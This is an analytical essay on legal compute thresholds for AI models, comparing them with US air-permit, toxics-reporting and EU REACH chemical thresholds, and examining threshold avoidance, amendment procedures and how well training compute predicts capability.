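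Bunching as narrow as in the air permits would hardly matter for AI safety. A plant that goes from 124 tons to 100 has cut its potential pollution by about a fifth, but training runs differ by powers of ten, so a 24% difference in compute is small. If the largest runs grow by a factor of 4.6 a year, as Epoch AI assumed in its median scenario, they grow by 24% in about seven weeks. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a developer can make up for the smaller run in about ten weeks. A model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP would be almost as capable as one trained with 1.24 × 10^25, but the law would treat them quite differently.

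The 24% reflects the costs of American air permits and need not hold for AI. A developer that expected heavy duties might cut a planned run from 3 × 10^25 to just below 10^25, a real reduction equivalent to about a year of progress in methods at the threefold rate. Mid-sized developers that don't need the largest models are probably the most likely to do this. A company planning a run of 10^27 would have to cut it by 90% to get below the American threshold. In the EU, a developer can also contest its classification after crossing the threshold, which makes staying below less valuable.

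### When compute falls for other reasons

Even a clear fall in training compute wouldn't prove that developers were avoiding a threshold. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 newsletter essay, points out that developers already want to spend less on compute for the same result, so a threshold gives them one more reason to do so. It contrasts this with American banking law, which puts stricter rules on larger banks and so works against their general desire to grow.

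Developers may use less compute for reasons unrelated to a regulatory threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each word fragment and was trained on 14.8 trillion fragments. By the usual rule of thumb, that takes about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold of 10^25. American export controls had limited DeepSeek's supply of chips, and an efficient design saved money, so the AI Act isn't needed to explain the low figure. OpenAI also seems to have used less compute for GPT-5 in 2025 than for GPT-4.5 earlier that year, according to Epoch AI, because it was getting better returns from reinforcement learning on a smaller base model. Outside estimates put both models well above 10^25 FLOP, so the reduction did not bring GPT-5 below the European threshold.

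The essay is less convincing about the leading developers as a group. They have generally used their efficiency gains for larger runs, which is why the biggest training totals have kept rising. So the incentive to save compute doesn't usually keep them below a threshold for long. The argument is stronger for smaller developers, who want a good model at the lowest price.

To distinguish avoidance from efficient training, a researcher would look for an excess of models just below 10^25 FLOP that appeared after the EU adopted its threshold, and check that there was no similar excess at, say, 3 × 10^24. Efficient training should reduce compute at every scale, so it should not cause bunching only below the legal threshold.

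### Chips designed to fit export limits

The AI industry has produced one clear case of sizing products to a threshold. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Within weeks, the chip maker Nvidia was offering a version of its A100 with slower links. In October 2023, the government dropped the link-speed test and relied on performance per unit of chip area and total processing performance, the measure later used for the 2025 chip allowance. Nvidia again designed new chips to comply.

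| Chip for China | Limit at the time | The chip's value | The original chip's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 (2022) | 600 GB per second between chips | 400 | A100: 600 |
| H800 (2023) | 600 GB per second between chips | 400 | H100: 900 |
| RTX 4090D (2023) | 4,800 units of processing performance | About 4,710 | RTX 4090: about 5,290 |
| H20 (2024) | 2,400 units, for a chip of its density | 2,368 | H100: about 15,800 |

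The H20 was 1.3% below its limit, much closer than most factories get to theirs. A chip maker can set the regulated values almost exactly. An AI developer has similar control over training compute, since it can stop a training run at any point.

Buyers lost different capabilities depending on which property the rule limited. The A800 and H800 had slower links but kept almost all the computing speed of the originals, and DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 H800s with software written to cope with the slower links. The H20 had only about 15% of the H100's processing performance, but its memory was larger and faster, which made it useful for running finished models. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20 too, though it later allowed sales to resume.

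Chips differ from models, and Nvidia had an unusually strong motive to redesign its chips because it would otherwise have lost a large market. A developer that crosses 10^25 FLOP only takes on extra duties. Nvidia's redesign therefore shows that the industry can respond quickly and precisely to a numerical limit, but not that AI developers will make the effort to stay below a reporting threshold.

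### Avoidance as a success

Bunching can be a sign that a threshold is working. If a plant cuts its emissions from 150 tons to 95 to avoid a permit, the neighbours breathe cleaner air and the regulator has one fewer major source to supervise. The cost of being a major source acts like a tax on pollution above 100 tons, and the firms that can cut emissions most cheaply do so. The same argument applies to AI if larger training runs are more dangerous. A developer that stops at 9 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 3 × 10^25 has built a weaker model than it could have, without a regulator having to inspect it.

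Reducing a quantity to stay below a threshold reduces harm only if the quantity is closely tied to the harm. A ton of nitrogen oxides that a plant doesn't emit can't damage anyone's lungs. But a developer that uses less computation may instead use better methods or train on a stronger model's outputs, which add little to its count, and its model could then be as dangerous as one above the threshold. Nvidia's H800 chip avoided an export limit in a similar way, by reducing link speed while keeping most of the computing power.

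The limit also has to reduce actual harm. If the operator of a synthetic minor never planned to run it more than 2,000 hours, a 5,550-hour limit doesn't reduce its pollution. The permit is still somewhat useful because the operator can't later expand the plant without telling the regulator.

A synthetic minor has a permit with limits that inspectors can check and citizens can sue over. A developer below a compute threshold makes no such commitment. The developer of a model at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP generally does not have to tell the regulator the total, and may add more computation the next month. An AI law could borrow the permit by allowing a developer whose planned run would cross the threshold to accept a binding cap instead and keep logs to prove compliance. Judging by the gas facilities, the cap would need to cover the model's whole life, state how computation is counted, and require data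 centre records that an inspector can compare with the developer's own figure.

To find out whether avoidance had reduced the danger, the regulator could run the same capability tests on models just below and just above the threshold. If the two groups scored alike, developers would have avoided the duties without making their models safer.

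## Changing the number: the 2006 reporting rule, its reversal and later amendments

A regulator may want to change a threshold that covers too many firms or the wrong ones. Its ability to do so depends largely on where lawmakers wrote the number and whom they allowed to change it. The EPA lowered its reporting thresholds for persistent chemicals and lead, but its two best-known attempts to raise a threshold failed, one in Congress and the other in the Supreme Court.

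### The short form and the long form

A facility that passes a Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) threshold normally files a Form R for each chemical. The form lists how many pounds went into the air, water and land, and how many the facility recycled, burned for energy, treated or sent elsewhere. Since the 1995 reporting year, a facility with little waste has been able to file Form A instead, which names the facility and the chemical but gives no quantities.

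Under the 1994 rule that created Form A, a facility qualified if its total waste of a chemical for the year, including what it recycled, was 500 pounds or less and it handled no more than a million pounds of the chemical. The EPA explained that this legally raised the reporting threshold to a million pounds for these facilities. A higher threshold must still result in reporting on a substantial majority of releases. The agency argued that Form A met this test because the public could learn from it that the facility's waste was between zero and 500 pounds.

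Form A saves less work than its length suggests, because a facility has to calculate its waste to find out whether it qualifies to use it. *Toxic Chemical Releases* (2007), a report by the Government Accountability Office, gives the official estimates for an ordinary chemical as 29.6 hours a year for Form R and 20.5 for Form A.

### The rule of December 2006

In October 2005 the EPA proposed raising the limit on Form A from 500 pounds of waste to 5,000, all of which could be released to the environment. It received more than 100,000 comments, or about 5,000 excluding mass mailings. By GAO's count, about 30 expressed support. The final rule of 22 December 2006 kept the 5,000-pound limit but allowed no more than 2,000 pounds of that to be released to the environment.

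| Condition for using Form A | Before the 2006 rule, and again from 2009 | Under the 2006 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Total waste of an ordinary chemical | 500 pounds | 5,000 pounds |
| Releases within that total | No separate limit | 2,000 pounds |
| Spills and other one-off events | Don't count | Count |
| PBT chemicals other than dioxins | Form R only | Form A if releases are zero and other waste is 500 pounds or less |
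| Dioxins | Form R only | Form R only |

The separate limit on releases gave firms a reason to recycle. A plant that released 3,000 of its 4,500 pounds of waste had to file Form R. If it recycled another 1,000 pounds instead of releasing them, it could switch to Form A.

The EPA estimated that 11,861 more reports, from 6,670 facilities, would qualify for Form A. If all of those facilities switched from Form R, they would save 123,404 hours and $5.9 million a year. The reports that lost their detail would cover 5.7 million pounds of releases, or 0.14% of the national total. The agency acknowledged that the real saving would be smaller, because facilities had used Form A for only 54% of the reports that seemed to qualify under the old limit. At that rate, they would save about 67,000 hours. Some firms preferred Form R because it let them publicize their efforts to prevent pollution, and others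 already used it to keep track of their materials.

### Hours saved and detail lost

GAO found that facilities could replace 22,200 of the nearly 79,000 Form Rs for 2005 with Form As. That is almost twice the EPA's figure, mostly because GAO's total seems to include about 10,000 Form Rs that already qualified for Form A under the 500-pound limit. The EPA's figure is therefore the better measure of what the rule changed, while GAO's shows how many detailed reports the public could lose if every eligible facility used Form A.

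GAO's local results were more damaging to the EPA's case. The rule would let 3,565 facilities stop reporting any figures. In 64 counties, residents could lose the detailed figures for every chemical on the register. One petroleum terminal in Los Angeles County had reported 13 chemicals, including benzene, and released less than 2,000 pounds of each. It could have put all 13 on the short form, hiding the details of up to 26,000 pounds of releases a year.

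Both agencies' figures can be right, because a few very large facilities account for most of the pounds in the national total. The EPA's 0.14% is a national figure, but Congress created the register so that people could learn about the factory nearby. The EPA also analyzed local effects. It found that minorities made up 41.8% of people living within a mile of a facility that filed Form R, and 43.5% near those that would have qualified for Form A under the original proposal. It concluded that the rule had no disproportionate effect on minorities.

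The claimed savings were also in doubt. Before a federal agency can require a form, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) must approve it, along with an estimate of how long it takes to complete. EPA staff had proposed 14.5 hours for a firm that had filed a Form R before. OMB raised this to 25.2 hours for ordinary chemicals and 47.1 for PBT chemicals, and also raised the estimate for Form A. According to GAO, these changes accounted for about 97,000 of the 123,404 hours of claimed savings. For ordinary chemicals, OMB relied on a 1998 survey with 18 respondents, although the EPA had more recent data from over 100. A separate engineering study commissioned by the EPA implied savings about 25% lower than the official figure.

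In testimony to Congress, GAO put the new rule's average saving at less than $900 per facility. The EPA estimated that its reporting software had already cut the work of reporting by 15% without removing any information, while the new rule would cut it by 3%.

GAO also examined how the rule came about. An EPA working group had dropped the 5,000-pound option because of its effect on the data. OMB preferred the option, and senior EPA managers put it back after the agency's offices had reviewed a draft without it. Staff finished the economic analysis of the option just before the Administrator signed the proposal. OMB objected to GAO's account of OMB's role. The EPA rejected GAO's recommendation to study the costs and benefits properly, so GAO suggested that Congress consider reversing the rule.

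### A lawsuit and a spending bill

On 28 November 2007, twelve states sued the EPA in a federal court in New York. They claimed that the rule violated the 1986 right-to-know act, according to the Center for Effective Government's *States Sue EPA for Reduced Reporting on Toxics*, and asked the court to restore the old requirements. No ruling in the case is easy to find, and Congress soon restored them itself. So it remains unclear whether a form without quantities can count as "reporting" on a substantial majority of releases.

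A provision of the Omnibus Appropriations Act, which President Obama signed on 11 March 2009, barred spending on the 2006 rule, declared the rule void and restored the earlier text. Crowell & Moring's *Congress Tightens Toxics Release Inventory Reporting for 2008 Chemical Data* identifies Senator Frank Lautenberg of New Jersey as the provision's author. ALL4 quotes its last clause, under which the earlier text applies "until any future action taken by the Administrator". Congress therefore cancelled the 2006 rule but left the EPA's power to change thresholds in place.

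EPA restored the 500-pound limit in its regulations on 27 April 2009, according to its *Toxics Release Inventory Form A Eligibility Revisions*. It did not invite comments because it had no choice about the content. The lawyers Culleen and Logan wrote in a newsletter that year that the change applied to reports for 2008, which were due on 1 July 2009. A firm that had filed a Form A under the looser rule since 11 March had to check it again and perhaps replace it with a Form R. They also report that EPA's new Administrator, Lisa Jackson, had been willing to restore the old limits herself. She said that many facilities weren't using Form A and that some seemed to have used it when they didn't qualify.

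The looser rule covered only the reports for 2006 and 2007, but it still damaged the data. For each Form A, the EPA's database assumes the midpoint of the possible range, which the 2006 rule raised from 250 pounds to 1,000. Suppose a factory releases 1,500 pounds of toluene every year and has no other toluene waste. If it uses Form A whenever it can, the database shows 1,500 pounds for 2005, 1,000 for 2006 and 2007, and 1,500 again for 2008. The factory's releases seem to fall by a third and then rise again, though they never changed. The EPA's science advisers had warned that the new limits would make the figures hard to compare over time.

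### Greenhouse gases and a number in the statute

The Clean Air Act's permit thresholds of 100 and 250 tons a year suit nitrogen oxides or soot, but burning fuel produces far more carbon dioxide than either. At about 0.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour of gas, a boiler of about 52 kilowatts, enough for a small apartment building, would have the potential to emit 100 tons a year.

In 2010, the EPA adopted greenhouse gas standards for cars. The agency believed that once it regulated a pollutant anywhere under the Clean Air Act, large sources of that pollutant automatically needed permits. It estimated that applying the act's emissions thresholds to greenhouse gases would increase applications for construction permits from about 800 a year to nearly 82,000. It also estimated that the number of plants needing operating permits would rise from fewer than 15,000 to about 6.1 million,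 and that the operating permit programme would cost the authorities $21 billion a year to run.

In what became known as the Tailoring Rule, the EPA replaced the thresholds for greenhouse gases. From July 2011, a new plant needed a permit because of these gases only if it could emit at least 100,000 tons of CO2 equivalent a year. A change to an existing large plant needed one only if it increased emissions by at least 75,000 tons. The EPA argued that Congress could not have meant to regulate millions of small buildings, and that the agency could phase in the statute.

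In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the Supreme Court voted five to four to reject the EPA's higher permit thresholds for greenhouse gases. Justice Scalia's opinion held that the numbers in the Clean Air Act were clear and that an agency may not rewrite clear terms to make a programme workable. The majority thought the EPA's need to multiply a statutory number by several hundred showed that it had misread the act. Greenhouse gases alone could not make a plant subject to the act's permit requirements.

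Justice Breyer pointed out in dissent that the act covers "any" source of 250 tons of "any" air pollutant. The majority avoided the absurd result by reading an exception for greenhouse gases into the second "any". Breyer would have read an exception for small sources into the first, which would have kept the largest emitters in the programme. His reading fits the purpose of a quantity threshold better, but it would also have let the agency choose which sources count as small.

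The Court ruled seven to two that if a plant needed a permit anyway because of another pollutant, the EPA could require it to limit its greenhouse gases with the best available control technology. The table shows hypothetical new plants in areas with clean air.

| Potential to emit in a year | The act's numbers applied to CO2 | EPA's rule from July 2011 | After the 2014 ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
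| Apartment building: 300 tons of CO2 equivalent, little else | Construction permit | No permit | No permit |
| Factory: 120,000 tons of CO2 equivalent, 90 tons of nitrogen oxides | Construction permit | Construction permit | No permit |
| Power station: 900,000 tons of CO2 equivalent, 400 tons of nitrogen oxides | Construction permit | Construction permit, with limits on CO2 | Construction permit, with limits on CO2 |

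The ruling only slightly reduced the share of emissions the EPA could cover. The government had told the Court that plants needing a permit anyway produced about 83% of greenhouse gas emissions from stationary sources, compared with 86% for all the plants covered by the EPA's rule. Owners of plants like the factory in the table could later ask the agency to cancel permits it had issued only because of greenhouse gases.

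Even for the surviving permits, the Court did not approve the 75,000-ton figure. It said the EPA could exempt trivial amounts of greenhouse gas but had not shown that amounts below 75,000 tons were trivial. The agency proposed a rule to justify the figure in 2016, but it doesn't appear to have finished it.

The EPA had a much stronger legal basis for the Form A rule, because the right-to-know act expressly allows it to revise thresholds. The Clean Air Act gives it no such power over the 100- and 250-ton thresholds. But the change to those thresholds, which failed in court, was better justified. Without it, millions of buildings would have needed permits under the EPA's reading of the act, whereas the Form A rule saved each facility a few hundred dollars.

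### REACH's bands after twenty years

The EU has not changed REACH's tonnage bands since it adopted the regulation in 2006. Like the one-tonne threshold, the higher bands are in the regulation's articles, so the European Commission can't change them through the committee procedure it used for nanoforms in 2018.

The Commission would have to propose an amending regulation to Parliament and the Council, and it has repeatedly postponed its wider revision of REACH. In September 2025, the Commission's internal board for reviewing impact assessments gave the draft a negative opinion, and the proposal planned for the end of that year did not appear. As of late 2026, there still seems to be no formal proposal. The ideas under discussion included registration of some polymers and a ten-year limit on the validity of registrations, neither of which would move the existing bands.

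The long delay has left gaps, as in the case of the firm with 900 kilograms of a nanoform. But it has done little harm to the bands, since a tonne of a given solvent is as hazardous in 2026 as it was in 2006. Firms also gained a stable rule, which matters when a test programme takes years. The same delay would be much worse for a threshold set in a unit whose meaning changes quickly.

### Who can amend a compute threshold

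The AI Act expressly lets the Commission change the compute threshold through delegated acts, a kind of power the EPA lacked under the Clean Air Act. Before changing the 10^25 figure, the Commission must consult experts from the member states. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, which either can extend by another three. They can block the act but can't rewrite it. At Epoch AI's median growth rate of 4.6 times a year, the largest training run would more than double in size during a six-month objection period. The procedure is slow compared with AI development but very fast compared with REACH.

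The power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either can also revoke it at any time. The EU therefore has simpler ways to restrain its regulator than Congress, which needed a clause in a spending law to undo the EPA's rule.

The Commission had not used the power by December 2026. The main amendments to the act that year, made by Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and in force since 27 July, seem to have left the threshold unchanged. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the regulation did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models. The changes the summary lists include later dates for high-risk AI systems and a new ban on certain sexual images, but no new compute figure. The Commission's consolidated text from July still contains the 10^25 threshold and the power to amend it. Parliament and the Council had to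 pass a regulation to postpone the high-risk dates, but the Commission could have changed the compute threshold without one.

California's approach is closer to the Clean Air Act's, since only the Legislature can change the 10^26 figure. The Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations on the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer and on the $500 million revenue test, but the Legislature can ignore them. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, by which time the largest training runs could be almost five times bigger than when the department wrote its advice.

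California's fixed threshold is less dangerous than the ones the EPA faced. The statutory air thresholds would have covered 6.1 million plants, while forecasts for the 10^26 threshold go up to perhaps 150 models by the end of 2028. The state would therefore have a manageable list even if its threshold became badly outdated. The greater risk is that the threshold misses a dangerous model trained with less compute, which the department, like the EPA, couldn't fix on its own.

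Executive Order 14110 was the easiest of all to amend, because it required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions and update them regularly. It was also the easiest to abolish, and a new president revoked it on his first day in office.

The 2006 rule is a warning for any regulator that can raise a compute threshold. Suppose one model has used 10^27 operations and nine others have used 3 × 10^25 each. Raising the European threshold tenfold would keep 79% of the total computation covered but exempt nine of the ten models. A regulator under pressure to cut paperwork could truthfully announce the 79%, much as the EPA announced 0.14%. Publishing a list of the models that would no longer be covered, with their test results, would be more useful.

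A regulator could also keep the threshold and reduce the duties just above it, as Form A does. A developer whose model passes 10^25 operations but scores low on tests of dangerous abilities could file a short notice each year instead of a full set of documents. The developer would still have to run the tests to learn whether it qualified, just as a factory must calculate its waste to learn whether it can use Form A, so the change would reduce its work only modestly. The regulator would at least know that the model exists.

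### Tying the line to the frontier

Several proposals would tie the compute threshold to the largest training runs automatically. A law might set it at a tenth or a hundredth of the largest run so far, or cover a fixed number of models each year. The nearest precedent is the EU's carbon border levy, whose threshold is recalculated yearly. Such a formula would avoid the EPA's problem with greenhouse gases, because the legislature would have authorised each new number. It would also make it harder to insert a large increase at the end of an internal review.

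The levy's formula uses customs data, but a compute formula would need the size of the largest training run, which its developer usually keeps secret. The regulator could use the totals that developers report, but publishing the new threshold would then reveal the largest total. To reveal less, the regulator could round the result to a power of ten, and change the threshold only when the result has changed a lot, as the Commission does for the levy.

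It is harder to decide which way the threshold should move. In December 2023, the European threshold of 10^25 operations was between a fifth and a half of the size of the largest known training runs. If the largest runs are now near 10^27, keeping that proportion would mean raising the threshold to between 2 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26. But if training methods have become three times as efficient each year, a developer can now match a 2023 model trained with 10^25 operations by using about 3.7 × 10^23. To keep covering models of that ability, the Commission would have to lower the threshold to that figure, which is less than 1/500 of the raised threshold.

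The AI Act gives grounds for both raising and lowering the compute threshold. Its definition of "high-impact capabilities" suggests a threshold that rises with the most advanced models, while its reference to better algorithms suggests a lower one. The carbon levy avoids this ambiguity because its regulation states a coverage goal. Until lawmakers say whether the compute threshold should identify the most advanced models or every model above a certain level of ability, a formula for updating it automatically would only follow one of these two readings.

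Lawmakers who raise a compute threshold would also need to decide what happens to models that were above the old one. After the 2009 reversal, firms could correct a report by filing a longer one, but an AI developer that stops monitoring a model because it now falls below the threshold can't reconstruct the missing incident records later. A simple transitional rule would keep such a model under the old duties until the regulator has tested it and agreed to lift them.

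## Does hazard per unit carry over from chemicals to compute?

Amending a threshold can correct a badly chosen number, but it doesn't help much if the unit is a poor guide to harm. A quantity can stand in for risk when one unit is about as hazardous as another, a unit's hazard stays the same over time, the hazards of separate units add up, and a larger quantity means more of the hazard reaches people.

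Carbon dioxide comes close to meeting all four conditions. A tonne causes the same warming whoever emits it, and whether it was emitted in 2005 or today. Two tonnes do about twice the damage of one. Everyone shares the same atmosphere, so a regulator doesn't have to ask who is exposed. Industrial chemicals fail some of these conditions badly, and training compute fails others.

### Tonnage against measured exposure

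REACH uses tonnage as a proxy for exposure. *Analysis of health concerns not addressed by REACH for low tonnage chemicals* (2023) calls tonnage a "pragmatic but clearly imperfect surrogate".

*Intake to Production Ratio* (Nazaroff, Weschler and colleagues, 2012) compares the production of chemicals with the amounts people absorb. It uses a national survey of urine samples to estimate the average American's daily intake of nine common chemicals, and divides each intake by the amount of that chemical made or imported per person. The result is the number of grams that enter people's bodies for every million grams that enter the economy. The table gives this ratio for six of the nine.

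| Chemical and a typical use | Made or imported, grams per person per day | Intake, micrograms per person per day | Grams taken in per million grams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisphenol A (raw material for hard plastic) | 9.8 | 5.6 | 0.6 |
| DEHP (softener for vinyl) | 0.82 | 550 | 670 |
| Di(n-butyl) phthalate (softener in coatings) | 0.094 | 71 | 760 |
| Para-dichlorobenzene (mothballs) | 0.094 | 97 | 1,040 |
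| Diethyl phthalate (solvent in perfume) | 0.094 | 730 | 7,700 |
| Methyl paraben (preservative in cosmetics) | Under 0.0021 | Over 380 | Over 180,000 |

Americans made or imported about 100 times as much bisphenol A as diethyl phthalate but took in 1/130 as much of it, so a gram of diethyl phthalate was about 13,000 times as likely to end up in someone's body. The difference probably comes from how the two chemicals are used. Manufacturers turn about 93% of bisphenol A into polycarbonate plastic and epoxy resin, and the reaction binds most of it into the material, whereas diethyl phthalate is used in perfume, which people put on their skin.

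Some of the spread comes from poor data. The EPA often publishes production only as a broad range, so Nazaroff and colleagues used a midpoint, which is probably why three chemicals in the table have the same production figure. The production register also left out firms producing less than 25,000 pounds a year, which could make methyl paraben's ratio too high. And the researchers mostly chose chemicals in consumer products, so the nine aren't a representative sample of industry. But none of this could account for a 13,000-fold gap. Of the nine chemicals, the one with the highest production had the lowest intake.

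Intake doesn't measure harm either. In 2023 the EU's food safety authority cut the amount of bisphenol A it considers safe to 0.2 nanograms per kilogram of body weight a day, a 20,000th of its earlier value. For a 70-kilogram adult that is 14 nanograms, and the average American in the study took in 400 times as much. Germany's risk assessment institute considers the new value far too strict. If the new value is even approximately right, a small intake of bisphenol A matters more than a large intake of methyl paraben. The chemical itself stayed the same, so its hazard did too, although the official estimate changed.

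### Toxicity per pound

Hazard per unit varies even more between chemicals than exposure does. The EPA screens the reports in the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) using potency weights for long-term harm to human health. The EPA's *RSEI Toxicity Weights* lists weights from 0.02 to 1.4 billion. One pound of the highest-weighted chemical therefore counts as much as 70 billion pounds of the lowest-weighted, which is almost ten times the total weight that American facilities reported to the TRI for 1998.

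The three plants below are invented, but their weights are well within the EPA's range.

| Plant | Pounds released | Weight | Weighted pounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent user | 200,000 | 0.5 | 100,000 |
| Paint factory | 40,000 | 25 | 1,000,000 |
| Metal plater | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |

The solvent user ranks first by pounds and the plater last, but weighting reverses the order. The plater releases 0.04% of the pounds and accounts for 90% of the weighted total. Toffel and Marshall (2004), in *Improving Environmental Performance Assessment*, call a plain sum of pounds a poor proxy for a facility's potential harm, and found that newspapers, scholars and government publications were using it anyway.

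The EPA's weights also leave out short-term poisoning and harm to wildlife, and they depend on whichever effect appears at the lowest dose, however mild. For most groups of related compounds, the agency assumes that the facility released the most toxic one. To estimate risk from hazard, it has to model where a release goes and who lives there, which can change the ranking again. The EPA warns that a facility's risk score can rise because the local population grew, even if its releases stayed the same.

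American law has one set of quantity triggers that varies with hazard. Anyone who spills more than the reportable quantity of a listed substance, which is 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 5,000 pounds, must notify the authorities immediately. Several researchers have used these quantities as toxicity weights, but Toffel and Marshall advise against it, because a low quantity may reflect flammability or harm to fish instead of danger to people.

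REACH makes almost no adjustment for hazard below one tonne, where firms don't have to register. Rudén and Hansson (2009), in *Registration, Evaluation, and Authorization of Chemicals (REACH) Is but the First Step*, consider this a compromise that made the law easier to implement. They point out that a small amount of a highly toxic substance can cause more problems than a much larger amount of a milder one.

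Their more serious criticism concerns the higher bands. They compared the data firms must provide at each tonnage with the data needed to classify a substance as hazardous under the EU's labelling rules. Below 100 tonnes, the required tests could not usually establish that a substance harms reproduction. Below 1,000 tonnes, they could not establish that it causes cancer, and above 1,000 tonnes a firm could still avoid the cancer study. REACH's volume-based tests are therefore unlikely to reveal that a substance made in small amounts causes cancer.

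Rudén and Hansson proposed extending REACH's 10-tonne data requirements to one tonne. Before the law passed, critics had also suggested choosing substances for testing by several criteria, including chemical properties and the results of cheap initial tests. REACH does this to a small extent for existing substances between 1 and 10 tonnes.

### What compute predicts

Training compute is a sign of what a model can do, which is closer to hazard than to exposure. Heim and Koessler also link it indirectly to exposure, since people use capable models more widely and rely on them more heavily. But more capable models may also make fewer mistakes, and Heim and Koessler say that nobody has the data to tell which effect is larger.

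The evidence that compute matters comes from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to models of many sizes. In an early version from 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss falls roughly like this:

Loss = constant × compute^(−0.05)

Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11%. Later work changed the details, but the pattern of steady, diminishing returns has held up well.

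Operations therefore don't add up the way tonnes of a pollutant do. By this formula, adding 10^25 operations to a model trained with 10^24 lowers its loss by 11%, while adding the same amount to a model trained with 10^26 lowers it by 0.5%. Ten models trained with 10^24 operations each are also not equivalent to one model trained with 10^25, whereas ten small factories that each emit 10 tonnes of soot harm a town's air as much as one that emits 100.

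Hazard per unit also differs between models trained with the same compute. In 2022, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with as much compute as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and about four times as much text. Chinchilla answered 67.5% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, over seven percentage points more than Gopher. Similar improvements arrive every year, which is why regulators and companies became interested in effective compute.

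A model's abilities follow its loss only loosely. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Its smaller versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and the score jumped at about 2 × 10^22 training operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which counts a nearly correct sum as wrong. That may explain why the improvement looks sudden, but a regulator often cares about the all-or-nothing result, such as whether a set of instructions for making a poison works.

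Still, the largest models were usually the best ones until recently. Transformer's late-2024 essay *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* observes that leading models tended to arrive in waves with similar abilities and training compute, such as GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Llama 3.1. Estimates of training compute for those three range from about 2 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 operations.

By the next spring the range of compute among frontier models was much wider. Bommasani and colleagues' report to California's governor lists xAI's Grok-3, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B as examples of frontier models in March 2025. Epoch AI puts Grok-3 above 10^26 operations, while the base models of R1 and QwQ-32B took about 3.3 × 10^24 and 3.5 × 10^24. Grok-3 therefore used at least 28 times as much pre-training compute as either Chinese model, and both of those were well below even the European threshold.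 The list isn't a ranking, and Grok-3 was probably the strongest of the three overall.

### Reinforcement learning and long reasoning

GPT-5 is the clearest case against ranking models by compute. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 correctly answered about 86% of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with about 71% for GPT-4.5. A legal threshold between their compute totals would have covered the weaker model but not the stronger one.

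OpenAI has not published the total training compute for GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, so the comparison depends on Epoch AI's interpretation of outside evidence. Unlike GPT-4.5, GPT-5 reasons at length before answering hard questions, so some of the gain comes from compute used at that stage. Heim and Koessler claimed that less compute means a weaker model if the training method stays the same, but the method changed between these two models.

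DeepSeek's published figures for R1-Zero, an experimental model related to R1, show how much the training method matters. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by training its V3 model further with reinforcement learning alone, on 512 processors for about 198 hours. At full rated speed, that is 3.6 × 10^23 operations, or 11% of the operations used to train V3. R1-Zero's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from about 16% to more than 70% during this training. By comparison, under Kaplan's formula, 11% more pre-training would have lowered the loss by 0.5%.

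Mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well because a computer can check the answers, so the same method may do less for other skills. R1-Zero also learned to write much longer chains of reasoning, so it used more compute on each answer. Even so, an operation of reinforcement learning improved its mathematics far more than an operation of pre-training did.

The essay in Transformer raised part of this problem in 2024, after OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length. It suggested counting the compute used for reinforcement learning, or even for inference. American and European rules now count reinforcement learning, which closes a loophole but also adds together two kinds of operation with very different effects.

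Long reasoning also weakens the link between training compute and hazard, because the same model can score much higher when a user pays for more inference, as OpenAI's o3 did. A chemical can also become more dangerous in use, for example if someone heats it, but REACH requires the safety assessment to consider the uses. A count of training operations does not reflect how much inference users will run.

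Compute probably still separates the leading models from ordinary ones fairly well, despite GPT-5's smaller total. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next generation to return to larger runs. David Sacks's figure for the leading models in late 2026, about 10^27, fits the older trend, though he gave it while arguing against a threshold. Compute is much less reliable for comparing models within a factor of ten of each other, which is the range where developers trying to stay below a threshold would be working.

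### One model, many copies

A chemical's tonnage is a yearly flow that customers use up or throw away. To supply ten times as many customers, a firm has to make or import roughly ten times as much, which raises the total reported to the regulator. Exposure and the regulated quantity therefore grow together, even if the ratio between them differs greatly from one chemical to another.

Unlike a chemical, a trained model can be copied without adding to its training compute. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, is a 140-gigabyte file that anyone who has it can copy. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that each text generation uses its own copy of the model, and that a model may serve hundreds of millions of people.

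Running the copies does take compute, and it can soon exceed the amount used in training. Suppose a model took 10^25 operations to train and needs 2 × 10^12 to write a word fragment. If 10 million people each ask it for 10,000 fragments a day, that takes 2 × 10^23 operations daily. After 50 days, inference has used as much compute as training, and after a year about seven times as much. A law that counts only training compute still treats the model as it did on the day of release, when it had no users.

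A small quantity can also do more harm if it can be copied. The harm from a stolen kilogram of a toxic chemical is limited by that amount, but someone who steals one copy of a model can run as many copies as the available processors allow. If the model can help plan a cyberattack, the victims may never have used it, so even a count of users would not include them.

One advantage of copying is that regulators can test one copy of a model and apply the results to every unmodified copy, whereas two batches of a chemical can contain different impurities. A regulator that examines 20 models thoroughly may have covered most of what the public uses.

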